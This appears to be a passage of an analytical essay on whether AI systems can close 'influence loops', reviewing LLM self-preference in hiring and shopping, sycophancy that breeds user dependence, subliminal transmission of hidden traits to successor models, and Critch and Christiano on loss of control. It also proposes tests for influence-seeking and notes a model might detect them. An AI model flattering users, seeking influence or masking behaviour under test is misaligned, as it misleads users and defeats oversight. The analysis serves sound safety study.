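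Lazar argues that if those who design or deploy a system have effective control over it, the power is theirs. A bank that scores loan applicants by computer has power over them just as it would if a clerk did the scoring. This is the clearest form of the instrument view, and it explains why ownership alone is not quite the right criterion, since a firm that owns a system but cannot correct it does not have effective control.

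Lazar also allows that some systems can have power themselves, which the instrument view would have to reject. Roughly, he thinks a system very likely has power if it can substantially affect people, could have acted otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. Systems that learn their own rules and work too fast, or on too large a scale, for their operators to supervise might qualify. He calls ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear examples of systems that exercise power over their users. He adds that a system does not have to be conscious or morally responsible to do so.

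In the chatbot examples, it is open to question whether the model or the company had power over users, because the answer depends on which kind of control counts. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, it showed that it effectively controlled which model people used, though not each reply the model had given them. Control over which model people use matters more for an influence loop, because it determines whether the system stays in use.

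### Power without other people's cooperation

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI to make the human version of the problem much worse. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she argues that a small group could gain control of the most important political and economic decisions while elections and laws remain formally in place.

Her main reason is that powerful people have always needed others. Running a huge company or staging a coup takes the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. If AI systems could do almost any work, a small group could carry out projects that most people would find abhorrent, and citizens would lose the bargaining power their labour gives them.

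This would also strengthen the feedback between wealth and power. Turning money into human labour is slow, because people have particular skills, may object to the work, and become harder to coordinate as an organisation grows. AI labour would have fewer of these limits, and its owner could pay for more copies. For example, if each extra $1 million buys work that brings in another $0.6 million, the gain is 0.6. If cheaper and better-coordinated labour raised the return to $1.1 million, the gain would exceed 1, and wealth would grow until it met some limit, such as the shortage of computing power that Hadshar mentions.

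One of her scenarios closely resembles the circular flow of power. Small groups within political parties already decide who can stand for election. In the scenario, they hand more and more of this work to biased AI systems run by large technology companies. These systems let through candidates who approve of the companies' actions. Voters still choose between the candidates and may be content, because the winner offers them generous state payments. Meanwhile, a small group decides on foreign policy and investment. If the politicians elected this way leave the companies' systems in charge of nominations, the loop is complete. The people behind the companies hold the power in this scenario, however much of the selection their software does.

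Hadshar thinks this could happen without a plot. She worries about deliberate power grabs, growing inequality and people losing the ability to make sense of what is happening, and she expects these to reinforce one another. When Qureshi suggested that deliberate attempts are more worrying than structural forces, Hadshar was inclined to agree, but said she finds the distinction confusing.

The scenario is an illustration, and Hadshar says it would be far more extreme than anything in the past. She would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI had stopped improving at the time of the interview. The strongest objection, which she takes seriously, is that nearly everyone would lose if the scenario happened and so has a reason to prevent it. She replies that people might fail to coordinate, especially if they depend on AI systems for their information.

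Remedies aimed at one powerful group can help another. Checking AI models for secret loyalties to a company's leaders would make it harder for a company to seize power. But it would stop well-meaning companies from adding a way to disable their systems if a government abused them. Officials could also misuse government oversight of AI companies.

### Does influence follow ownership?

If the instrument view is right, a system's influence should grow while it serves whoever owns or runs it, and they should drop it when it stops doing so. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update fits this, but it is an easy case because the company had an earlier version ready to restore.

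The history supports the prediction less than it first appears to. The members of the German party funded it with their subscriptions, and the leaders were formally their employees. If influence followed ownership, it would have stayed with the members. Soviet officials, too, supported Stalin while he served their interests and could not remove him when he stopped. In both cases people gained the power, but not the people who were supposed to have it. Those who serve others can become independent of them once there is no replacement or no working procedure for dismissal. A firm that depends on software it cannot replace would face a similar difficulty, even if the software did not seek power.

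It can also be unclear whose interests count. A vendor owns its screening tool and wants clients to renew their contracts, while an employer runs the tool and wants good staff. In case (c) of the hiring example, the staff also vote on the tool, and its supporters among them may keep it when the firm's owners would prefer another. Someone who holds the instrument view can reply that the staff now have the power, and staff are people. That is true, but if the view can assign the power to whichever people turn out to have it, we can't use it to predict anything.

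A fair test would have to name the owner in advance. Researchers could look for screening tools that had become worse value for employers, perhaps because of a price rise or a better rival, and measure how long each employer took to switch. They could then compare employers that gave people hired through the tool a say in renewing it with otherwise similar employers that did not. If influence simply follows ownership, both groups should switch equally fast.

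## Whether deployed AI systems close the loop

Even without that comparison between employers, one can check the three links of an influence loop separately in AI systems already in use. Four uses of language models have enough evidence to make this worthwhile: screening job applications, choosing between goods or papers, talking to users, and helping to build later models. A link counts here as measured if someone has observed it, even in a laboratory, and as inferred if it only follows from other findings or from people's incentives.

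### Models that screen resumes

Many applicants now write their resumes with a language model, and employers increasingly use such models to read them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested what happens when the same model does both. They used 2,245 resumes from the website LiveCareer, written by people in 24 occupations before such tools were common. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B, each resume without its opening summary and had them write a new one. They then showed each model only its own summary and the human one, in random order, and had it choose the stronger candidate.

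The main measure is the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the other one. A regression estimates this gap for summaries that match on length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the resume. If β is the weight that remains on having written the summary,

self-preference = e^β/(1 + e^β) − 1/(1 + e^β)

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305, so the first term is 91%, the second is 9%, and self-preference is 82%. Six of the seven models scored between 67% and 82%, and Mistral-7B scored 28%. A much smaller LLaMA model, which the researchers added to study the effect of size, showed no self-preference. The exact range is not settled, since an October 2025 conference abstract by Xu and colleagues gives 68% to 92%, and Robert H. Smith School of Business' *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026) still calls the study a working paper.

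The controls may also miss some differences in quality. In an example from the paper, the human summary opens with the kind of job the person wants, while most of the models' versions list qualifications and past jobs taken from the rest of the resume. A reader who has to judge skills and experience from the summaries alone has a good reason to choose the second kind.

Xu and colleagues ran two further checks that partly address this. When they asked the models only to polish the human summary and keep its content, self-preference was weaker but still large for most models. They also had 18 people judge pairs of summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B consistently chose their own version even where these people thought the human one was better. But only three people judged each combination of writers, on 30 pairs each.

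The models' preferences were much less consistent when the competing summary came from another model. With the statistical controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 percentage points over GPT-4o's and by 15.5 over LLaMA's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and LLaMA showed little preference either way. When human judgements replaced the statistical controls, no model significantly favoured itself over another model.

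The large figures may therefore reflect a preference for AI text in general rather than for a model's own text. Xu and colleagues could not separate the two because they did not ask each model to choose between a human summary and one by a different model.

They also simulated shortlisting. In each run, a model chose four of ten resumes for interview. The resumes came from five candidates, each with one version containing a human-written summary and another containing the model's own. Across the 24 occupations, resumes with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in those such as agriculture. Taken at face value, this is a selection tilt of 1.23 to 1.6, a range that includes the 1.5 in the hypothetical firm that hires with a screening tool. But each resume in the simulation competes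 against another with the same career history, so the style of the summary often decides the outcome. Style would probably matter less in a real pool, where candidates differ in more important ways.

### Newer models and stricter controls

That study used models from 2024 or earlier. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating it on newer ones. Eleven models wrote cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job. Nine of the eleven, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the applications from 1 to 10.

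When the evaluators saw both the CV and the letter, self-preference was small. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated applications with its own letters 0.22 points above its average, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. Part of each gap isn't self-preference, because the nine evaluators together also rated these three writers above average, by 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12 points respectively. Subtracting this leaves about 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02. By comparison, well-suited candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderately suited ones on their CVs alone.

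Pagan and colleagues trace most of the remaining preference to measurable features, such as how closely a letter matches the job advertisement and how easy it is to read. After they controlled for the job, the candidate and the evaluator's strictness, these features explained almost exactly as much of the variation in scores as the writer's identity did, which leaves little for self-recognition to explain.

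Small differences can still matter near a cut-off. In the worst combination, the strong candidates wrote their letters with Llama-3.1-8B, which runs free on a laptop, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the 25 strong candidates then lost their place on the shortlist because of the model they used.

This audit is fairly good evidence that models don't strongly prefer their own text to that of other models, at least in cover letters. It included no letters written by people, so it can't show whether newer models still prefer AI text to human text by margins similar to those of 2024.

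Results from other tasks are mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares the average scores ten models gave their own work and the work of others. Before controls were applied, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 scored their own work significantly higher, while Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored theirs significantly lower. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappears with controls.

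In medicine, by contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds self-preference in every judge it tests, though the size of the preference varies about ninefold. Whether the preference is visible can depend on the measure. One judge gave its own answers lower scores than other judges gave them, but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Because it scored every model's answers strictly, only the ranking revealed its preference.

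Difficult questions can make a judge model falsely appear to prefer its own answers, because a model that can't tell a right answer from a wrong one may choose its own wrong answer for that reason alone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter baseline, the rate at which the judge accepts an equally bad answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess over that rate as self-preference. Xu and colleagues' comparison with human text has no equivalent baseline.

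Sensitivity to style is another possible explanation, and it doesn't require self-recognition. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 artificial candidates and presented each one's record in five ways, including bullet points, paragraphs and AI-polished prose. Changing only the presentation reversed 28.5% to 45.6% of small open models' choices between two candidates. A reversal can correct a mistake as well as cause one, so these figures measure instability, not a preference for AI prose. But a screener this unstable can easily come to favour a particular writing tool's output without recognising it.

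### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing self-preference. In the first, they told the model not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the resume. In the second, they took a majority vote among the model and two much smaller LLaMA models that had little or no self-preference.

| Self-preference against human text | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
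| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The vote works better, but perhaps because the small models add noise to the decision. If two coin tosses replaced them, the large model's choice would lose only when both coins went against it, a quarter of the time, and its self-preference would be cut exactly in half. Its sensitivity to everything else would also be halved, including real differences between candidates. The smaller of the two LLaMA models was not far from a coin toss, since the regression explained almost none of its choices. An employer should therefore check that the panel still picks better candidates before adopting it.

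Pagan and colleagues suggest using one model to help applicants write and a different one to screen them. This is sensible if each model favours its own output, but it would do little about a bias that all models share.

### From a shortlist to more influence

So far this evidence concerns only the first link in the loop, the tilt. Xu and colleagues suggest that over repeated rounds of hiring, the dominant model's style could become entrenched among applicants and reinforce its advantage, which they call "lock-in". But their simulation covers a single round, and no applicant in it changes tools after being rejected.

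Lock-in would also require employers to use the screening model more, since they choose which model screens applications. Applicants choose the model that writes their applications, and if they learned which model an employer used, they might subscribe to the same one. That would bring its maker money, but it would not increase the number of applications the model screens.

Employers may automate screening partly because they receive more applications than they can read. Pagan and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and Horton in which giving both sides of a labour market generative AI increased applications without improving matches. This pressure to automate would exist even if the screening model had no preference for AI text, because AI makes applications easier to write. Such a preference could add to the pressure by giving applicants another reason to use AI, but nobody has measured how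 much it adds.

Widespread AI use can also weaken the loop. Galdin and Silbert found that on Freelancer.com it made written applications much less informative, and that employers hired able workers 19% less often. An employer who noticed this might stop asking for cover letters and rely on interviews or work samples, which would give a model that judges prose less influence on hiring.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many government agencies and smaller companies use general-purpose language models for screening, but note that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get. The Stanford study of 156 employers has data from a deployed product, but that product scores games rather than prose. In hiring, then, researchers have measured the tilt towards AI text, at least in older models. It is an inference that this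 tilt changes the applicant pool, and the effect of such a change on the screener's influence is unknown.

### Models that choose goods and papers

A similar preference appears when a model shops for someone. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) collected human-written advertisements for 109 products. GPT-4 reduced each one to a plain list of features, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 then wrote a new description from the list. The researchers gave several models both descriptions of the same product and asked them to recommend one to a client.

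GPT-4 recommended the product with GPT-4's description nearly 90% of the time. Human research assistants, who didn't know who had written each description, chose GPT-4's version 28% of the time. Since both descriptions advertise the same product, Laurito and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that AI prose makes a model favor whatever the prose describes. They concede that the models might instead be better than people at choosing products.

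Laurito and colleagues call their result for scientific papers inconclusive. GPT-4 chose the paper with GPT-4's abstract 77% of the time, but the human assistants also did so 60% of the time, so the models may write better abstracts.

Many models also tend to choose whichever option comes first. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this bias from favouring either text, but the bias still pulls the results towards 50% and can hide a strong preference. In the paper's example, a model picks the first option 80% of the time regardless of content and the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases, so it picks the AI text only 58% of the time overall.

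Do models favour their own text here or AI text in general? The later published version of the study helps to answer this, because the same five models both wrote and chose, and it added film summaries. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt its results from the public data. Each model's text has some general appeal, and each choosing model has some general leaning towards AI text. After allowing for both, the own-model premium is

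γ = average share for a model's own text − average share for other models' text

where each share is how often the AI text beat the human one. For products these averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, a premium of 1.3 points. Across products, papers and films, the premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data would almost certainly have revealed a premium of five points. A smaller one may exist, but it would be minor next to the shared taste. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, against 36% for the human judges in the published version.

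Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares this interest. The calculation uses public counts, so anyone can check it. It covers only five models, none released after 2024. It has one model text per item, so it can't show whether models would recognise their own writing if asked.

The experiments stop at a single choice, so they do not test the rest of the loop. Sellers who learned of the preference would have a reason to let AI write their advertisements, which would spread AI writing. Laurito and colleagues fear that the cost of AI tools could become a kind of tax on taking part in the market. But AI shopping assistants would gain influence only if people let them make more purchases, which the experiments did not measure. If people like AI descriptions less, as the human judges did, some might stop reading listings and leave the choice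 to an assistant. Others might go back to shops whose descriptions they trust.

### Users who return to flattering models

A chatbot's replies can affect which users stay and what they come to want, even though it doesn't choose its users. Users have some influence over the chatbot's future, because they decide how often to use it and whether to pay.

According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), eleven leading models approved of users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Two experiments with 1,604 participants tested how people respond to this flattery. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

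This is the most direct evidence in any of the four cases that a system's bias can change how people treat it. Two of the links have been measured to some extent. The models flatter more than people do, and people trust them more in response. But people who say they would use a model again may not do so. An experiment that gave people a flattering or a plainer model for several months, and let them switch, would show whether flattery increases actual use and whether the effect wears off.

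Users can affect how long a deployed model stays available, as happened with GPT-4o. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users campaigned to get it back, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

For those months, users' attachment made the model more likely to be kept, which is part of influence as defined here. It's less clear that flattery caused the attachment. OpenAI had withdrawn the most flattering version in April 2025, months before the campaign, and people can miss a familiar tool for other reasons, such as liking its tone or having built a way of working around it. The campaigners were also self-selected, so their number is weak evidence of how the average user felt.

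The episode does show that this return path is limited, because users could delay the company's decision but not make it themselves. Those who then moved to a newer model in ChatGPT benefited OpenAI but not GPT-4o, and those who left for a competitor benefited neither.

### Models that help to build their successors

Language models now write some of the data on which developers train other models. A model could therefore shape its successor without anyone noticing. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an example, which they called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, the researchers told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats while it continued sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes became enthusiastic about cats too, although the training data never mentioned them.

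Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model. It did not appear when the teacher and student were built on different base models. If that holds generally, hidden traits would pass most easily within one developer's line of models.

How far this applies to ordinary training is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the GPT results harder to explain. If this attribution is right, a developer who trains all of a model's parameters faces less risk from such data.

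A fondness for cats doesn't give a model more influence. To close an influence loop, the trait would have to make people rely on the successor more, or make the successor likely to choose similar training data for its own successor. The experiments show that a trait can pass from one model to another, but they don't test whether a model choosing its successor's data would favour data that carry its own traits.

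Models also do a growing share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

Given the evidence on self-preference, someone other than Claude should check those ratings. But a constant tendency to exaggerate Claude's part can't easily explain the rise. If the raters had doubled every figure, the true share would still have grown from under 0.5% to 13%. A change in the raters or in the kind of work they assessed is harder to rule out.

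This is the clearest sign in the four cases that people are giving AI systems more to do, but it isn't evidence that the systems' own choices caused the increase. The simplest explanation is that newer models are better at research, so staff give them more of it. Some of that improvement may come from work by earlier Claude models, which would make this a feedback loop through competence, as when people give a hiring tool more decisions because it is accurate. To test whether the models' choices contribute, Anthropic could have people make a randomly selected share of the choices about training data and tests, then compare how much work staff give the resulting models.

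### The system, its maker or AI in general

If the missing links did exist, the influence gained in hiring and shopping would mostly go to AI in general. For example, if applicants write half of all resumes themselves, five AI models write 10% each, and every screener is 1.5 times as likely to pass an AI-written resume as a human-written one, then AI's share rises from 50% of the resumes submitted to 60% of those selected. Each model's share rises from 10% to 12%, so no model gains on the others.

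If models preferred the output of other models from the same company, the company would benefit even after it retired a particular model. Żatuchin surveys two studies that tested for this preference, excluding cases where a model judged its own text. One found that judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and the other found a preference of 6.6 points within the GPT family and 11.5 within Google's Gemma family. But in the data on products, papers and films, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not favour each other. Those data include only one such pair, so they can't settle whether models prefer others from the same company.

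Flattery could benefit a particular system because users may become attached to its manner, as the campaign to keep GPT-4o suggests. But if users stay when the company changes the model, the company benefits for longer than the model does. Whether a system increases its own influence through successor models depends on whether they count as the same system. A series of Claude models has done a growing share of research, and Anthropic decides which of them to train, use and retire.

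| Case | The system favours some people or inputs | This changes the population | The change gives the system more influence | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Measured: strong for AI over human text in 2024 models, small and uneven for a model's own text in newer ones | Inferred: applicants have a reason to use AI | Unknown | AI in general |
| Goods and papers | Measured for goods, unclear for papers | Inferred: sellers have a reason to use AI | Unknown | AI in general |
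| Users | Measured: models approve of users' actions more than people do | Measured in the short term: more trust and willingness to return | Inferred: users won GPT-4o about six more months, but perhaps not because of flattery | The maker, and for a time the model |
| Successor models | Unknown whether models favour data that carry their own traits | Measured in fine-tuning experiments: some traits pass to the next model | Unknown: Claude's share of research has grown, but its own choices may not be the cause | The maker and its line of models |

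## Whether such a loop needs agency

None of the experiments on hiring, shopping, flattery or training data tested whether a model behaved as it did because doing so would increase its influence. A loop may not need a system that acts for that reason. Whether a loop can start without agency is a separate question from whether it can last without it. Agency might also change what a running loop does.

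The hiring example partly answers the first two. The tool in case (c) wins every vote with a fixed bias, so it could be a page of written rules. The staff who vote are agents, but they only have to like the tool, not plan its growth. In the simulated news feed of Krueger and colleagues, an automatic step copies the most accurate recommenders, so nobody votes.

### Degrees of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, don't divide systems into agents and non-agents. They name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

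- *Underspecification* is how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- *Directness of impact* is how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- *Goal-directedness* is how far it behaves as if someone had built or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning* is how far its design or training makes it link decisions over time to achieve a goal, or predict a long way ahead.

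For example, someone who uses a search engine to review the literature on a subject has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the notes. A system that does all of this when given only the subject is more agentic than the search engine.

The table applies this scale to three kinds of selection system. The ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

| | Fixed screening rule | Retrained recommender | Language-model agent that runs hiring |
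|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low: the firm writes out every criterion | Medium: engineers choose the measure, and training finds ways to raise it | High: the firm asks for good staff and leaves the method open |
| Directness of impact | High if rejections go out automatically | High: nobody checks each list | High if it can send offers, low if a manager approves them |
| Goal-directedness | Low | Medium to high | High within a task |
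| Long-term planning | None | Low if training rewards the next click, higher if it rewards return visits | Medium, and higher if it keeps notes between tasks |

A fixed rule that sends out its own rejections can have great influence but hardly any agency. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about factory robots, which can work for long periods without an operator but only carry out a set task.

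The scale also doesn't measure what a system is aiming at. An agent that runs hiring could score high on all four characteristics and never do anything to get its contract renewed. Neither agency in this sense nor influence-seeking can therefore be inferred from the other.

The rating can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Chan and colleagues write that even simple predictive algorithms gain agency if their training leads them to shift users' interests instead of predicting them better. In the unit tests of Krueger and colleagues, an outer selection step made learners behave this way without changing their objective. Such a learner does no long-term planning by design, but the learner and the outer step together behave somewhat as if they were planning long-term.

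Chan and colleagues share some critics' concern that calling AI systems agents hides the people responsible, but they reject the conclusion that AI agency is a myth. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee is also an agent. Likewise, if a screening tool had some agency, that would not excuse the firm using it.

### Explaining a tool by its effects

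Suppose that every screening tool still in use after several years favours people who support it. One possible explanation is that the tools do this because it keeps them in use. Social scientists call explaining something by its effect *functional explanation*. It seems to require either that causes run backwards or that somebody intended the effect. The philosopher G. A. Cohen and the social theorist Jon Elster argued about it at length, mostly over Marx's claims that institutions exist because they serve the economy or the ruling class.

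Cohen thought such explanations could be sound. On his account, the explanation is a fact that holds from the start, that the institution *would* have that effect, so the later effect does not cause anything earlier. Suppose factories in an industry grow when larger ones would be cheaper to run, and not otherwise. It is then reasonable to think they grew because size cuts costs, even before anyone knows how this happened. Managers may have foreseen the savings. Or some factories may have grown for other reasons, such as prestige, and driven smaller ones out of business, which Cohen calls a Darwinian version. He also describes a Lamarckian version, named after the biologist who thought that organs adapt through use. A recommender retrained on its users' clicks is closest to this version.

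A thing's usefulness does not always explain why it exists, however. Cohen imagines ten communities that will fall apart unless they adopt a religion. A prophet visits all ten, but only one converts, because it likes his looks, and the other nine fall apart. The surviving community needed a religion, but that need is not why it converted.

Elster held that explaining an institution by its benefits takes more than a correlation between the two. He agreed that some behaviour has benefits that nobody intended and that even the beneficiaries don't trace back to it, but he denied that such benefits normally explain why the behaviour exists. *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012), a blogger's commentary on Elster's 1982 article, quotes his reason: "there is no sociological analogy to the theory of natural selection". The blogger replies that theories of cultural evolution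 offer such an analogy, provided that people copy patterns of behaviour and some patterns survive better than others.

Elster later conceded that Cohen's position was hard to fault in principle. But he still thought that the only workable approach in practice was to find the full feedback mechanism, the steps by which an institution's effects keep it going. Tracing all of those steps turns the functional explanation into an ordinary causal one. Schwartz (2022), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, therefore argues that Elster's demand for mechanisms supports functional explanation better than Cohen's defence, which relies on general laws.

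An influence loop can supply the mechanism Elster asked for. Suppose 100 firms like the one in case (c) each buy a screening tool. By accident, the tools in 50 firms are 1.5 times as likely to select a supporter as a non-supporter, and the tools in the other 50 have the opposite bias. After a year, supporters have risen from 50% to 52% of staff in the first group and fallen to 48% in the second. If every firm then votes, the first group keeps its tools and the second drops them. The surviving tools all favour their supporters and survived for that reason, although no vendor or tool planned it.

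This also shows that Cohen's story of the prophet leaves something out. The need for a religion explains why every surviving community has one, even though it does not explain why the community in the story converted. Similarly, the votes explain why only tools with that tilt remain, even though no tool acquired its tilt in order to win votes.

Another reason Elster doubted the comparison with natural selection was that societies usually change too fast for institutions to finish adapting to them. This is a good objection to the claim that an institution is the best possible one for its purpose, but an influence loop does not require an institution to be close to optimal. If a merger reset the staff in case (c) to half supporters every five years, the supporters' share would never pass 60%, instead of approaching 100%, but the tool would still win every annual vote.

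His warning about common causes is harder to set aside. In an example he takes from the historian Paul Veyne, people in classical antiquity accepted their low position, which was useful to their rulers. But severe inequality produced both the acceptance and its usefulness, so the benefit to the rulers did not explain the acceptance. Similarly, a firm under pressure to cut costs might automate its hiring and also recruit people who are comfortable with software. Use of the tool and the number of its supporters would then increase together without either causing the other. Interrupting the supposed mechanism while the cost pressure stayed the same would distinguish this case from a real loop.

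### Processes that outlast their members

A loop may also continue after everyone and everything in it has been replaced. Andrew Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes processes that tend to reach the same outcome no matter which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade one member.

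In his main fictional example, companies adopt software that manages staff, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, regulators lose track of them, and the companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies and retain them as customers. The result is the same each time because competition rewards faster production regardless of who does it.

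Critch does not think this rules out an explanation in terms of agents. He compares the agent-based and process-based explanations to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body. But the two explanations suggest different remedies. Someone who focuses on the agents will try to give each one a strong preference against pushing people aside, while someone who focuses on the process will try to reduce the competitive pressure.

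The evidence on language models in hiring fits his idea in one respect. If screening models prefer AI text in general, the preference remains when an employer switches to another vendor's model, and applicants still have a reason to use AI.

A process that doesn't depend on particular agents may still need some agents. Managers buy the software in every version of Critch's story, and banks or regulators respond to it. The story supports the claim that such a process can last without any one planner, but doesn't show that the process could last if nobody in it made choices.

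In the discussion of the post, Christiano and others objected that the companies' behaviour makes sense only if their AI systems are already failing their owners. A company that served its shareholders would also automate and invest efficiently, but would then spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted. Its AI chief executive would warn the board about where things were heading and, if food or oxygen ran short, would work to secure them. Competition can explain why the companies produce so much, but not why they would stop using any of it for people.

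Critch replied that the boards themselves give up control. At first, the AI executive consults its board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even after the AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all of them slowed down, but they fail to agree to do so. Critch also objected to treating a system as simply aligned or not, because small errors add up. A system that makes the right decision 99.99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting 10,000 independent decisions right.

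Christiano's side seems stronger on the end of the story, since it is hard to see why systems that mostly serve their owners would let them starve. Critch's reply is more convincing about the beginning, when boards hand over decisions they would rather keep. An influence loop needs only the beginning, but at that stage the software gains influence because companies compete. This would be an influence loop only if the software's own choices contributed to it, for instance by making its company more successful than slower rivals.

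### Agents that don't seek influence

Before the argument about influence-seekers, Christiano's essay describes a scenario that people sometimes take as a case of losing control to systems that aren't agents. In it, society increasingly uses machine learning to improve whatever it can measure, such as reported crime, economic output or life satisfaction. The figures get better while the things they are supposed to measure do not, and people gradually lose the ability to find out what is really going on.

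But a later exchange between Christiano and the researcher Richard Ngo led to the correction that the systems in this scenario are neither narrow nor non-agentic. This is plausible on Chan and colleagues' scale, because such a system would score high on underspecification and goal-directedness. To keep reported crime low while actual crime continues, it would have to find methods that its designers never specified, and probably keep using them for a long time.

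The systems in this scenario try to do well at their jobs as people measure them, and they gain influence because they appear to succeed, whereas the influence-seekers in the other scenario act to take control. This scenario therefore illustrates how an agent could gain influence as a by-product, but it is not evidence that a loop can work without agency. The fixed hiring tool and the urn model are better evidence for a loop without agency in the selecting system.

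### What foresight adds

Agency can still greatly affect how a loop develops. Elster points out that when conditions change, adaptation without a planner can only move towards what works now, not what will work later.

In the version of case (c) where supporters start at 40% of staff, the tool loses an early vote but would win a later one. A system that could predict this might try to win the early vote through hiring alone, but more than nine in ten new hires would have to be supporters. That would take a tilt of over 13.5, which somebody would probably notice. A less conspicuous option would be to persuade the firm to sign a long contract that delays the vote.

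Foresight could also help to break a loop. A system that aimed at good hiring and could predict the effects of its choices might report its own bias, which a written set of rules cannot do. The effect of agency on the loop therefore depends on what the system aims at.

### Tests that tell the cases apart

A firm could learn something about a tool's agency by changing the tool's circumstances and watching whom it selects. The table gives the expected results for the hiring example, assuming that the planning system learns of each change.

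| The firm's change | Fixed rule | System retrained on past results, without foresight | System that plans for its own influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the renewal vote to an outside board | Keeps favouring supporters | Changes only after retraining | May change before the board's first vote |
| Hides what applicants think of the tool | Stops favouring supporters, unless it already used other clues | May find other clues after retraining | Looks for other clues, or for another way to secure renewal |
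| Commits to retiring the tool and its successors on a fixed date | Keeps passing over better candidates for supporters | Does the same until retraining | Stops, because votes no longer help it |

One test is to cut the return path by taking the vote away from a tool's supporters. If the tool keeps favouring them, the vote was probably not guiding its choices at the time, though earlier votes may have helped produce the tilt by removing every tool that lacked it. If the tilt disappears only after retraining, the change doesn't require foresight, so the firm should keep the tool's parameters fixed during the test.

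Even an immediate change is ambiguous in a language model, because the model might treat the announcement as a sign that the firm disapproves of favouritism. The firm could check this by announcing, in a separate trial, an equally prominent review of hiring that has no effect on renewal. If the tilt disappears in that trial too, the model is probably responding to the perceived disapproval. A model that recognises the test may also deliberately keep its behaviour the same.

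If a tool loses access to people's opinions and finds another way to favour its supporters, it is more than a fixed rule, but it can do this without a plan to gain influence. When Williams and colleagues filtered the training data of their booking chatbot, it changed tactics, and ordinary training on users' ratings can explain the change.

The new route may come from people around the tool rather than from the tool itself. In Critch's restaurant example, the group reaches its destination after losing a leader because someone else takes over. If the tool's supporters on the staff responded to the change by recommending their friends, its hires would look the same as if it had found new clues. To find out which had happened, the firm could give the tool a fixed set of invented applicants, so that nobody else could affect the pool. Critch notes that an agent could be loosely defined as any process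 that keeps working when someone interferes with one of its members, but he advises against this for his own examples. By that definition, the test would detect agents almost everywhere.

A failure to find another route is weak evidence of safety, because the tool may lack the ability or may not have had enough time.

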